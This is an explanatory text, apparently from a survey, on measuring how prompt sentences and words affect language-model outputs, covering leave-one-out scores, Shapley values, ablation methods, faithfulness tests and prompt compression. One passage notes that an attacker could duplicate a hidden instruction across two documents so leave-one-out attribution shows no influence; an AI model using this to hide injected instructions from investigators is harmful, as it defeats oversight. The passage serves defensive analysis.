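On XSUM, another set of news articles to summarise, MExGen's figures were about twice those of Granite's own ranking when the researchers used Granite's log-probabilities instead of text. DeepSeek-V3's own ranking came closer to MExGen, and on CNN/DailyMail it was as good as leave-one-out, so the gap may be smaller still for stronger models.

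In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 64% preferred attributions based on BERTScore to those based on log-probability, and 31% preferred the reverse. The survey shows which attributions people find convincing, not how well the attributions predict the effect of removing sentences from the context.

### Repeated facts and facts that work together

Leave-one-out scores were close to those of more elaborate methods in these tests, but they can still understate the contribution of overlapping sentences. Suppose two sentences in a context state the same fact. The right answer has a probability of 0.9 with either sentence or both, and 0.1 with neither. Together the sentences contribute log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits, but both leave-one-out scores are zero because removing only one sentence leaves the probability at 0.9.

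Shapley values average over both orders. Whichever sentence comes first adds 3.17 bits and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.58 bits. For any number of parts, the Shapley value of part j is

φ(j) = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the output measure when only the parts in S are present, d is the number of parts, and the sum is over every set S that doesn't include j. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before j. The values always add up to the difference between the full prompt and the prompt with all d parts missing.

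The opposite case is a question that requires two facts from different sentences. Suppose the response's probability is 0.9 when the context includes both sentences and 0.1 when it includes one or neither.

| | Same fact twice | Two facts needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither, one, both | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out score of each sentence | 0 | 3.17 bits |
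| Sum of leave-one-out scores | 0 | 6.34 bits |
| Shapley value of each sentence | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Interaction | −3.17 bits | +3.17 bits |

The interaction is the effect of both sentences together minus the sum of their effects when each is added alone. It is negative when the sentences overlap and positive when they depend on each other. Shapley values sum to the combined effect in both cases but do not distinguish between them. A reader who saw only the two values of 1.58 could not tell whether deleting one of the sentences was safe.

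ContextCite's linear model has the same limitation. With enough ablations and no LASSO penalty, its weight for a sentence is the effect of adding that sentence, averaged over all combinations of the others. For the repeated fact, adding either sentence raises the logit by 4.39 if the other is absent and has no effect if the other is present, so each weight is 2.20. Each weight is also 2.20 when the two facts are needed together.

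ContextCite's weights diverge from Shapley values when a fact has more copies. With five copies, the other four are all absent in only one of every 16 combinations, so each weight is 0.27 and the weights add up to 1.37 instead of 4.39. Shapley values for the same logits would give each copy 0.88. With ten copies, there is about a 97% chance that all of 32 random contexts would contain at least one copy, and ContextCite would then have no evidence that the fact mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear model fails when many sources repeat the same information, and they suggest setting aside a few ablations to check its predictions.

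Approximations to leave-one-out can also give zero to sentences that repeat a fact, though they differ in how they handle the repetition. If two paragraphs state the same fact, AttriBoT's hierarchical scoring gives both a low score and may discard both. If it keeps one, that paragraph becomes the only source of the fact in the shortened context, and its sentence receives the full 3.17 bits. The sketching method would correctly estimate both leave-one-out scores as zero. Its guarantee covers only the accuracy of those estimates, not whether leave-one-out scores are the right ones to compute.

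*JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) searches for a small combination of prompt tokens that jointly affects the response, instead of scoring each part separately. It uses a randomised search because there are usually too many combinations to try them all. A context of 98 sentences, for example, has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 groups of three. A set can show that two facts work together, which separate scores cannot, but it doesn't show how to divide the effect between them.

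### Sharing out a change in entropy

Shapley values can divide any number that depends on which parts are present among those parts. Researchers usually apply them to a model's prediction, but *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara et al., 2023) applies them to the prediction's uncertainty. In the paper's example, an outcome's average depends on one feature and its spread depends on another. Shapley values for the predicted average give the second feature no credit, even though it determines how reliable the prediction is.

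Their remedy is to change v(S). If v(S) is minus the entropy of the outcome given the features in S, the Shapley values add up to the total entropy change. Other choices of v(S) divide up the KL divergence, or the pointwise mutual information between the features and the true outcome. For the two sentences that state the same fact, and a question with only two possible answers, the results are as follows:

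| Quantity shared out | Total | Each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gain of the right answer | 3.17 bits | 1.58 bits |
| KL divergence | 2.54 bits | 1.27 bits |
| Entropy change | 0 | 0 |

The entropy change is zero because the sentences replace a confident answer with an equally confident opposite one. Shapley values only divide up the quantity a researcher chooses, so when that quantity is the entropy change, they give the sentences no credit for the reversal.

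*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to outputs with several ordered components, such as a forecast for each hour of a day. It defines three levels of attribution. The marginal level uses the entropy of each component separately, the sequential level uses the entropy of each component given the earlier ones, and the joint level uses the entropy of the whole output. By the chain rule of entropy, a feature's joint score is the sum of its sequential scores.

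The measured effect of a sentence depends on the level at which it is measured. Suppose a prompt asks for two words, each "yes" or "no", and the model chooses each independently with equal probability. Adding the sentence "Use the same word twice" reduces the joint entropy from 2 bits to 1. Each word is still equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so the sentence has no effect at the marginal level. At the sequential level, its effect is 0 bits on the first word and 1 bit on the second, because the first word now determines the second.

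Neither method was designed for prompts. Watson and colleagues work with models that make predictions from a fixed list of features, and Koenen and colleagues mention language models as an example of sequential output but demonstrate their method on forecasting. Anyone applying these methods to a prompt would have to settle three things:

- What a missing part means. Watson and colleagues average over the values that a missing feature could have taken. There is no obvious distribution of sentences that could have stood in a particular place, so a researcher must delete the sentence, mask it or draw replacements from a chosen collection. With deletion, the scores still add up to the total change, but this total is no longer necessarily the information that the parts carry about the answer.
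- How to limit the number of combinations. Eight parts have 256 subsets, and 98 sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹, so anything but a short list of parts requires sampling.
- How to estimate entropy for each combination. A multiple-choice question needs one run per subset. For free-form answers, 100 sampled responses for each of 256 subsets would come to 25,600 responses, and each estimate would still have the problems of wording and sample size that affect any entropy of free text.

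Kernel SHAP reduces the number of combinations by estimating Shapley values with a weighted regression. This regression resembles ContextCite's but gives more weight to contexts with almost all or almost none of the sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite picked out sentences with more influence than Kernel SHAP did, especially with few ablations. They used the top-k drop, which measures the effect of removing sentences from the full context, not how fairly a method divides the credit.

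### Splitting credit or measuring unique reliance

The choice between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values depends partly on the purpose of attribution. Liaw and colleagues deliberately measure the effect of a single deletion from the full prompt, which is what a person editing that prompt needs to know. If two sentences state the same fact, a score of zero for each correctly indicates that either can be deleted on its own. It doesn't show that both can be deleted, because the effect of deleting both may differ from the sum of their scores.

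The same zeros can mislead someone investigating why a model gave a harmful answer. An attacker who hid an instruction in two documents could make both leave-one-out scores zero, even if the instruction completely determined the response. Methods that average over many combinations would give both documents a positive score.

Splitting credit, however, rewards repetition. If websites A and B each state the same fact once, each gets 1.58 bits. If B adds a second copy, the three sentences get 1.06 bits each, and B's share rises from half to two thirds, although it has added no new information. If scores determined which publishers a service cited or paid, B would have a reason to pad its pages. Critics argue that repeating content should not increase a source's credit, and that a score should reflect only what a source adds to the rest.

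Measuring only what a source adds would prevent padding, but if A were the only source of a fact, its score would fall from 3.17 bits to zero as soon as B copied the sentence. Treating all of a website's copies as one part would stop B from gaining by repeating itself, and A and B would again get 1.58 bits each. However, B could still publish the copies under several names, and someone would have to decide how similar two sentences must be to count as copies.

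No single score can both divide credit among sentences and measure what each sentence adds to the rest. If two sentences are exact copies, equal scores that add up to 3.17 bits must be 1.58 bits each, but each copy adds zero bits when the other is already present. Leave-one-out is the better choice for editing a prompt, as long as the editor recalculates the scores after every deletion. Shapley values are easier to defend for dividing credit, provided that copies from the same source count as one part. An investigator should also remove suspected duplicates together, because this can reveal an influence that none of the separate leave-one-out scores shows.

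## Deleting, masking or averaging out a word

Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and ContextCite all compare a prompt with a version that lacks some part of it, but there is more than one way to take a part out. The choice matters less for a whole sentence, because the text around the gap usually still reads normally. It matters much more for a single word. In the sentence "He is a green hand", an example from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), a researcher could remove "green" in three ways:

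- Deleting the word leaves "He is a hand", which moves "hand" one position to the left and no longer describes a beginner. In other sentences, deletion breaks the grammar.
- Masking puts a special token or a vector of zeros in the word's place. The other words keep their positions, but the model may never have seen such a thing in the middle of a sentence.
- Replacing the word, for example with "left", produces natural text but adds new content.

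The measured change therefore includes both the loss of the word and a side effect of removing it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity* uses a mask token, on the grounds that it cancels the word's meaning without creating an out-of-distribution input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words in a question with the padding token, which normally fills out short inputs to a fixed length. Older experiments give reason to doubt that any such token is neutral.

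### Confident answers to meaningless questions

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied the effect of repeatedly removing the words that seem to matter least. They measured a word's importance by its leave-one-out score, which is how much the probability of the model's original answer falls when that word is removed.

Input reduction deletes the least important word, recomputes the importance scores, and repeats as long as the model's answer stays the same. Estimating the scores from gradients saved time and picked the same words as full deletion.

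Input reduction shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The removed words contributed −0.22 bits, measured as a likelihood gain.

Feng and colleagues found the same pattern on three tasks: SQuAD, the source of the Tesla question; VQA, in which the model answers a question about a picture; and SNLI, in which it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, to an average of 1.5 to 2.3 words. They then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly:

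| Task | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The model's accuracy on these examples stayed at 100% because the procedure stops before the answer changes. When people compared the reduced texts with texts of the same length made by deleting words at random, they chose the reduced ones about half the time (54% for SQuAD, 42–51% for the three kinds of SNLI example and 62% for VQA).

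Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage described two teams. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first. Without it nobody could tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the model rather than in the score, which correctly showed that the model was not using the team's name.

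The scores were also unstable. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, removing one unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence. Nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to be uncertain about meaningless input. They therefore fine-tuned the models to maximise

Σ log p(y | x) + λ Σ H(p(· | x̃))

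where x is a normal input with answer y, x̃ is a reduced input, H is entropy and λ sets the balance between the two goals. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on the reduced questions rose from 31.7% to 51.6%. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

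These were small networks, each built for one task, and they could not reply that a question made no sense. A current language model could ask what "did" means. The networks also still had the passage, which may have contained only one likely answer. Even so, the experiments show that a model's confidence after a deletion can be a poor guide to how much information the remaining words contain.

### What a model has learned about strange text

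A common objection to ablation is that the model's confidence might fall either because the prompt has lost information or because the new prompt looks odd, and ablation can't separate the two. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that this objection is too weak because, for a particular trained model, the cause is unambiguous. The researcher replaced some words, and that changed the prediction.

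A word's score depends partly on the model's output for the altered input. If nothing like that input appeared in training, the output depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that set the model's initial weights. Hase and colleagues object that such a score is "socially misaligned", because people expect it to reflect what the model learned about the word from its training data.

They illustrate this with a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token, an input the model never saw while learning the task. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, both give "excellent" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9. The word's likelihood gain is then 0.97 bits in the first copy and 0.12 bits in the second, although both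 copies learned the same thing about "excellent".

To find out which ways of removing tokens leave inputs least strange to a model, Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that read text in both directions. They took the inputs from SNLI and from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and trained ten copies of each model. They removed the same tokens from each input in five ways, so they treated any difference in accuracy as a sign of how strange the result was to the model.

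Using mask tokens and blocking attention to the removed tokens gave the best accuracy. Replacing words with vectors of zeros was up to 10.5 points less accurate than using mask tokens, and deleting them was up to 4.7 points less accurate than blocking attention. Averaging over plausible substitutes from another model was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. But accuracy is a questionable measure of how strange the text with substitutes is, because a substitute can turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one and still read naturally.

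Hase and colleagues propose training the model on such inputs. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This counterfactual training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. It raised accuracy on ablated inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the ways of removing tokens.

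Training on reduced inputs with the original label is closer than it seems to the remedy of Feng and colleagues, who train for uncertainty on such inputs. If the remnant "the" appears equally often with each of three labels, a model minimises its training loss by giving each label a probability of one third. It learns to make uncertain predictions for remnants that carry no information about the label and confident predictions for those that do.

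Counterfactual training also changed the results of standard tests such as sufficiency, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when it sees only a few chosen tokens. On SNLI, a random search for the best tokens to keep found fragments that made an ordinary model slightly more confident than the whole text did, a sufficiency score of −1.5 points. With a counterfactually trained model, confidence fell by 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make it easier to find fragments that push confidence to an extreme.

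The method isn't guaranteed to remove all influence of the random starting point. It also requires training the model, so it can't be used on a commercial model available only through an interface. Large language models are trained on plenty of broken and incomplete text, so a prompt with a deleted word may be closer to their training data than it was to that of BERT, which was trained on complete sentences. This is a guess, though, and a mask token could be more of a problem for a model trained without one.

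### Training on the shortened text

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, go further and train a separate model for each kind of ablation. They measure usable information, a quantity that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. For a context X, a next word Y and a class V of models,

I_V(X → Y) = min E[−log p₁(Y)] − min E[−log p₂(Y | X)]

The first minimum is over models in V that aren't given the context X, and the second is over models that are. This means training the best possible model without the context and the best possible one with it, then comparing their average surprisal.

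Usable information can be far smaller than mutual information. In an example from O'Connor and Andreas, a text contains a scrambled ("hashed") version of a password, followed by the password. The scrambled version almost determines the password, so the mutual information is high, but the usable information is zero because no practical program can reverse the scrambling.

To find out which features of a context matter, they define the share of usable information that an ablation removes:

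share removed = (L_ablated − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

Here L_full is the average surprisal of a model trained with the full context, L_ablated that of a model trained with the ablated context, and L_none that of a model trained without the context. A share of 0 means the ablation removed none of the information a model could use, and a share of 1 means it removed all of it.

They trained models with GPT-2's design from scratch on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Each model read 512 tokens of ablated text followed by 512 tokens of normal text, and they measured its predictions separately for the first and second halves of the normal text:

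| Change to the earlier text | Share removed, first half | Share removed, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute still earlier text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

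In the first half, usable information fell by only 20% when just the nouns were kept, and by 13% when nouns and verbs were kept. In the second half, keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs improved the predictions. By definition, usable information can't be negative, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter context reduced overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training text.

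They then repeated the test with one model trained only on normal text and padding, ablating its context only at evaluation. Shuffling groups of three words within sentences again did little damage. But removing whole classes of words now did a lot of damage, even when the same removal had not harmed the retrained models.

Suppose the average surprisal is 3.0 bits per token with the full context and 3.2 without it. When the context is reduced to its nouns, a model that was never trained on lists of nouns might score 3.16, and a model trained on such lists 3.04. The same ablation then removes 80% of the benefit for the first model and 20% for the second. Only the 20% describes how much of the information was outside the nouns, since the 80% depends on how well one existing model predicts without the other words.

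A person editing a prompt for a deployed model needs the 80% figure, because that model will process the edited prompt. The 20% figure is more relevant to someone designing a new model or choosing its training text. It is an average over a large body of text, so it doesn't provide a score for a word in one particular prompt. Measuring it also takes a lot of compute, and O'Connor and Andreas needed roughly 100 training runs.

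### Averaging over the words that could have stood there

Another approach makes the altered prompts more natural without changing the model. A researcher can replace the word with each possible substitute and average the model's outputs, rather than leaving a gap. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) did this for text classifiers, using BERT to estimate how likely each substitute was.

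Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do it without a second model. Let w be the token in question, a the part of the prompt before it, b the part after it, and r the response. Their attribution score is

A(w) = log [p(r | a, w, b) / p(r | a, b)]

The denominator is the probability of the response when the token in w's position could be anything. It is not the probability after deleting w, which would remove the position too. The score is therefore the pointwise mutual information between the token and the response, given the rest of the prompt.

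A language model reads from left to right and can't compute the denominator directly, because the prompt has an unknown token in the middle. The derivation takes two steps. First, write the denominator as an average over every token t in the vocabulary:

p(r | a, b) = Σ p(r | a, t, b) × p(t | a, b)

The model can compute p(r | a, t, b) by reading the prompt with t in place of w. The weight p(t | a, b) depends on text on both sides, so the second step is to rewrite it with Bayes' rule:

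p(t | a, b) = p(t | a) × p(b | a, t) / Σ p(u | a) × p(b | a, u)

where the sum is over every token u in the vocabulary. Every term on the right is the probability of some text given the text before it, which is exactly what a language model computes.

Suppose the prompt is "The dog barked at the postman. What made the noise?" and the response is "A dog". To keep the sum short, assume only three words could follow "The".

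| | dog | man | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after "The" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the rest of the prompt | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Product | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| Weight (product divided by the total, 0.02) | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Probability of the response "A dog" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The denominator is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.125 × 0.10 + 0.075 × 0.10 = 0.78, so the score of "dog" is log₂(0.95/0.78) ≈ 0.28 bits. Without Bayes' rule, the weights would be 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and the score would be 1.8 bits. The lower score is correct under this definition because "barked" already suggests a dog.

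As this example shows, the score measures only what a word adds to the rest of the prompt. Like any leave-one-out score, it gives little credit to a word whose information is repeated or implied elsewhere in the prompt, even if the model relies on that word. It does improve how the word is removed, because most of the weight goes to tokens that fit the text on both sides, so the average depends mainly on prompts that read naturally.

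However, the weights are only as accurate as the model's predictions of the prompt. Models trained as assistants mostly learn to write responses. G. and Lindsey found that the same text has a different entropy in the user's turn than in the assistant's.

The method requires one run for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt needs about 2.6 million runs, compared with 32 for ContextCite. Shilpika and colleagues used graphics processors at a national supercomputing centre and suggest including only the most probable tokens in future.

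*Double Trouble* (2021) offers some support for that idea. It limited input marginalization to the ten most likely substitutes, and the result on a deletion test barely changed, from 0.478 to 0.473. But the two versions' word scores had an average correlation of only 0.72, so individual words could still receive quite different scores. The shortcut is also harder to use with a left-to-right model. BERT proposes substitutes using the words on both sides of the gap, while a left-to-right model uses only the words before it, so its most likely tokens after "The" might not include "dog".

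### Contextual entropies

The weights p(t | a, b) form a probability distribution over the tokens that could fill a position, and Shilpika and colleagues call its entropy the contextual entropy. They compute it from the rest of the prompt, both with and without the response. In the example, including the response lowers it from 0.91 to 0.20 bits, because the answer "A dog" makes it nearly certain that the missing word was "dog".

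Contextual entropy measures uncertainty about a word in the prompt, unlike the entropy of the answer distribution. Bayes' rule connects it to the attribution score, which can also be written as

A(w) = log [p(w | a, b, r) / p(w | a, b)]

The score is thus the amount by which the response raises the log-probability of the prompt token. In the example, the response raises the probability of "dog" from 0.80 to 0.974, which again gives a score of 0.28 bits. A negative score means the response fits some other token better than the one the user wrote.

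### Eight small models and seven prompts

Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo and small versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen. They wrote seven short prompts based on existing benchmarks. The prompts included unfinished stories, a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched, and "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?" For each prompt, they scored one response from each model with each of two ways of choosing tokens.

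Labels such as "Sentence" and "Question" often had high scores. "Passage", which the models split into two tokens, scored lower. One half of a word can largely be predicted from the other, so a token-level score can understate the importance of the whole word.

To check the scores, they replaced each prompt token with its most likely substitutes and had the model respond again. When the replaced token's score was far from zero, the responses varied more and the original response recurred less often. This is reassuring, although the check tests much the same thing as the score.

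In most of the models, tokens with scores near zero also had low contextual entropy, meaning that the rest of the prompt nearly determined them. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had more tokens with near-zero scores and high entropy. Shilpika and colleagues call these noise tokens and take them as a sign that a model has not fully learned the distribution of its training text. But even a perfect model would have some, because a word can be hard to guess and still have no effect on the answer, like "red" in "My neighbour bought a red car. What is 2 + 2?" The pattern is only suggestive, since it comes from seven prompts and two older models.

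They also used the scores to repair a prompt. Llama 3.2 1B answered the Cassini question with "1997", then rambled about "a simple declarative sentence". The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model gave a higher probability to an ending that suggested "Sentence". When they changed the label to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent. They infer that the "Passage" and "Question" format was unusual in the model's training data. A simpler explanation for the negative score is that the response mentioned a sentence, which made the word "Sentence" more likely in the prompt.

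The question mark at the end of the Cassini question scored close to zero, even though the response greatly changed the distribution over what could have stood there, with a KL divergence of 12.15. The response began with "1997?", so "in" became a much better fit for that position, as in "When was the Cassini launched in 1997?" The attribution score missed this change because it covers only the token that the user wrote, not the alternatives that the divergence includes.

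Shilpika and colleagues compared their method with five others on six of the models, using four tests of whether the scores predict the effect of removing or changing tokens. They report that it did better than the others or came close in most cases. The comparison used only seven prompts, too few to establish a ranking, and all of the models were small. The experiment shows that the score can be computed and gives plausible results, but it doesn't show that the results justify using thousands of times as much computation as simpler methods.

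### Tests that favour keeping more words

Comparisons of this kind also depend on the test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in two tests called Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Zhao and Shan had introduced in 2024 to avoid the abrupt removal of words. Both treat a word's attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability:

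- Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and replaces the rest with zeros. A good method should leave the model's output almost unchanged.
- Soft-NC removes each word with a probability equal to its score. A good method should change the output a lot.

The expected number of words that Soft-NS keeps is the sum of the scores, so a method can do well just by giving high scores. If it gives every word a score of 1, Soft-NS removes nothing and Soft-NC removes everything. The method then gets the maximum result of 1 on both, even though its scores don't show which words matter.

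Huang and Chan found this effect in practice when they tested Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews:

| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which is Huang and Chan's own and combines attention weights with gradients.

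Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the new scores average π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. Taking their square roots (α = 0.5) gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The words' ranking by score doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

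On the corrected Soft-NS, random scores came last on average for both Llama and Mistral 7B, as they should. The corrected Soft-NC separated the methods less clearly. On Llama, random scores averaged 0.779, ahead of attention weights at 0.768 and Value Zeroing at 0.766. Grad-ELLM had the best average, 0.919, but this was due to one of the five datasets, BoolQ. Over the other four it averaged 0.55, slightly below attention weights and Value Zeroing at 0.57. For each dataset, Huang and Chan also chose the number of model layers that worked best for Grad-ELLM, which may have given it an advantage.

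The correction controls how many words the test removes but not how strange the remaining text looks. It still replaces removed words with zeros, which did up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens in Hase and colleagues' experiments. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from natural text and suggest combining their correction with more realistic replacements.

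## Shortening prompts by removing predictable words

Like the ablations described so far, prompt compression removes parts of a prompt, but it does so to reduce processing time and memory rather than to measure the parts' effect. Testing every possible deletion would take more computation than it saved, so a compression method needs a quick way to guess which words matter. Two methods from 2023, Selective Context and LLMLingua, use surprisal to make this guess. A small language model predicts each token from the text before it, and the method deletes the tokens that were easiest to predict.

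### Selective Context

Li, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, introduced Selective Context, which has three steps:

1. Compute the surprisal of each token with the small model. Li and colleagues do this one sentence at a time, because models tend to find later text more predictable.
2. Merge tokens into phrases and add up their surprisals.
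3. Rank the phrases and delete those below a chosen percentile.

Adding up the surprisals of a phrase's tokens favours long phrases. A phrase of three tokens with 2 bits each scores 6 bits, so it outranks a single token with 5 bits. In one example, deleting half the phrases removed only 43% of the tokens.

The tests used news articles, scientific papers and ChatGPT conversations. Li and colleagues compared each model's response to the shortened text with its own response to the full text. The figures below are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words two texts share:

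| Share deleted | Selective Context | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.714 | 0.666 |
| 50% | 0.642 | 0.576 |
| 80% | 0.464 | 0.450 |

Choosing what to delete by surprisal worked better than deleting at random, but the advantage had nearly disappeared when 80% of the content was deleted. The scores measure agreement with the model's output from the full text, not correctness, so a model scores well when it repeats an earlier mistake. Li and colleagues report that deleting half the content cut memory use by 36% and generation time by 32%, but in their worked example memory use fell by only 20%, from 77.7 to 61.9 gigabytes.

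### LLMLingua

Selective Context treats all parts of a prompt alike, and it ignores the effect of one deletion on the predictability of later words. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLingua*, tried to fix both problems. Their method scores text by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so it ranks single tokens in the same order as surprisal does. It works as follows:

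1. Set a separate budget for each part of the prompt. The default is to keep about 85% of the instruction and 90% of the question, and to make most of the cuts in the worked examples.
2. Rank the worked examples by perplexity and keep the highest-ranked ones until they fill twice their budget.
3. Split the remaining prompt into segments of 100 tokens. Score the first segment and delete its most predictable tokens. Put the shortened segment in front of the second one, score the second in that new context, and continue to the end.

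They also fine-tune the small model on the large model's responses, to bring the two models' probabilities closer together. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the results were:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All, complete | 2,366 | 78.9% |
| One, complete | 422 | 77.1% |
| Shortened by LLMLingua | 446 | 79.1% |
| Shortened further by LLMLingua | 117 | 77.3% |
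| Shortened by Selective Context | 157 | 44.2% |
| None | 11 | 48.8% |

LLMLingua made the prompt 20 times shorter and lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. But one complete example did almost as well as the full set of examples, so most of the original prompt was redundant, regardless of how predictable its words were. Selective Context did worse than a prompt with no examples.

When Jiang and colleagues scored all the tokens in one pass instead of segment by segment, accuracy at the milder level of compression fell from 79.1% to 72.9%. LLMLingua was less successful on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where shortening the prompt to a seventh of its length reduced accuracy from 70.1% to 56.9%.

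Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DAC*, later tested both methods on Qwen2 7B. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, the average score was 46.9 with the full text and 17.1 without it. Deleting half the text reduced the score to 33.5 with Selective Context and 33.7 with LLMLingua. They also found that a token's surprisal often changed sharply when the token before it was deleted, which helps explain why LLMLingua's repeated scoring works better than a single pass.

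### Predictability and contribution

Jiang and colleagues justify deleting predictable tokens by arguing that these tokens add little information, so removing them should have little effect on the large model. This conflates a token's surprisal, which measures how hard it is to predict from the preceding text, with its contribution, which is how much removing it changes the answer.

Consider the prompt "Whatever you do, do not press the magenta button. Should I press the button?" The right answer is "No". Plausible figures for two of its words are:

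| | "not" | "magenta" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the preceding text | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Surprisal | 0.04 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Probability of "No" with the word | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability of "No" without the word | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Likelihood gain of "No" | 4.3 bits | 0 |

A filter based on surprisal would delete "not" from "Whatever you do, do not press the magenta button" long before it deleted "magenta", and this would reverse the instruction.

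The filter does have a sound argument behind it. Suppose a researcher averages over possible substitutes for a word, as Shilpika and colleagues do, instead of deleting it. The word's contribution is then the amount by which the response raises the word's log-probability. No probability can exceed 1, so the contribution can't exceed the word's surprisal given the rest of the prompt. If that surprisal is also 0.04 bits for "not", and every alternative would make the sentence an instruction to press the button, the average probability of "No" is 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.952, and "not" contributes only 0.04 bits.

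The two results differ because averaging keeps the missing word's position, while deletion removes it. A model could guess the missing word in "Whatever you do, do ___ press the magenta button", but "Whatever you do, do press the magenta button" is a complete sentence with no sign that a word is missing. Low surprisal therefore means a word would be easy to restore, but a compressed prompt doesn't show where to restore it. The filter also uses only the text before the word, while the limit depends on the text on both sides.

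Zhao and colleagues found a similar mismatch between surprisal and attention. Across 200 passages, the correlation between a token's surprisal and the total attention it received was only 0.095. When they shortened prompts by 10%, deleting the tokens with the most attention did more damage than deleting tokens at random. The experiment shows that a ranking by surprisal can miss tokens the model relies on, although attention is also an imperfect measure of contribution. Adding attention to the ranking and recomputing surprisal between rounds of deletion raised the LongBench score to 37.8, well below the score for the full text.

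### Comparing perplexity with and without the question

Neither of the 2023 methods looks at the question when deciding which parts of a document to delete. A follow-up method does. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LongLLMLingua*, give each token a score that they call contrastive perplexity, the token's perplexity without the question minus its perplexity with the question placed first. In practice they use logarithms. If x is the token, c the text before it and q the question, the score is

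s(x) = log₂ [p(x | q, c) / p(x | c)]

Jiang and colleagues identify this with the pointwise mutual information between the token and the question, conditional on the preceding text. By Bayes' rule, it also equals the number of bits by which the token makes the question more likely:

s(x) = log₂ [p(q | c, x) / p(q | c)]

The paper's appendix also treats the score as proportional to p(q | c, x), because it assumes that the probability of the question is constant. That assumption is wrong, since p(q | c) changes as the preceding text grows, but the link to mutual information doesn't depend on it.

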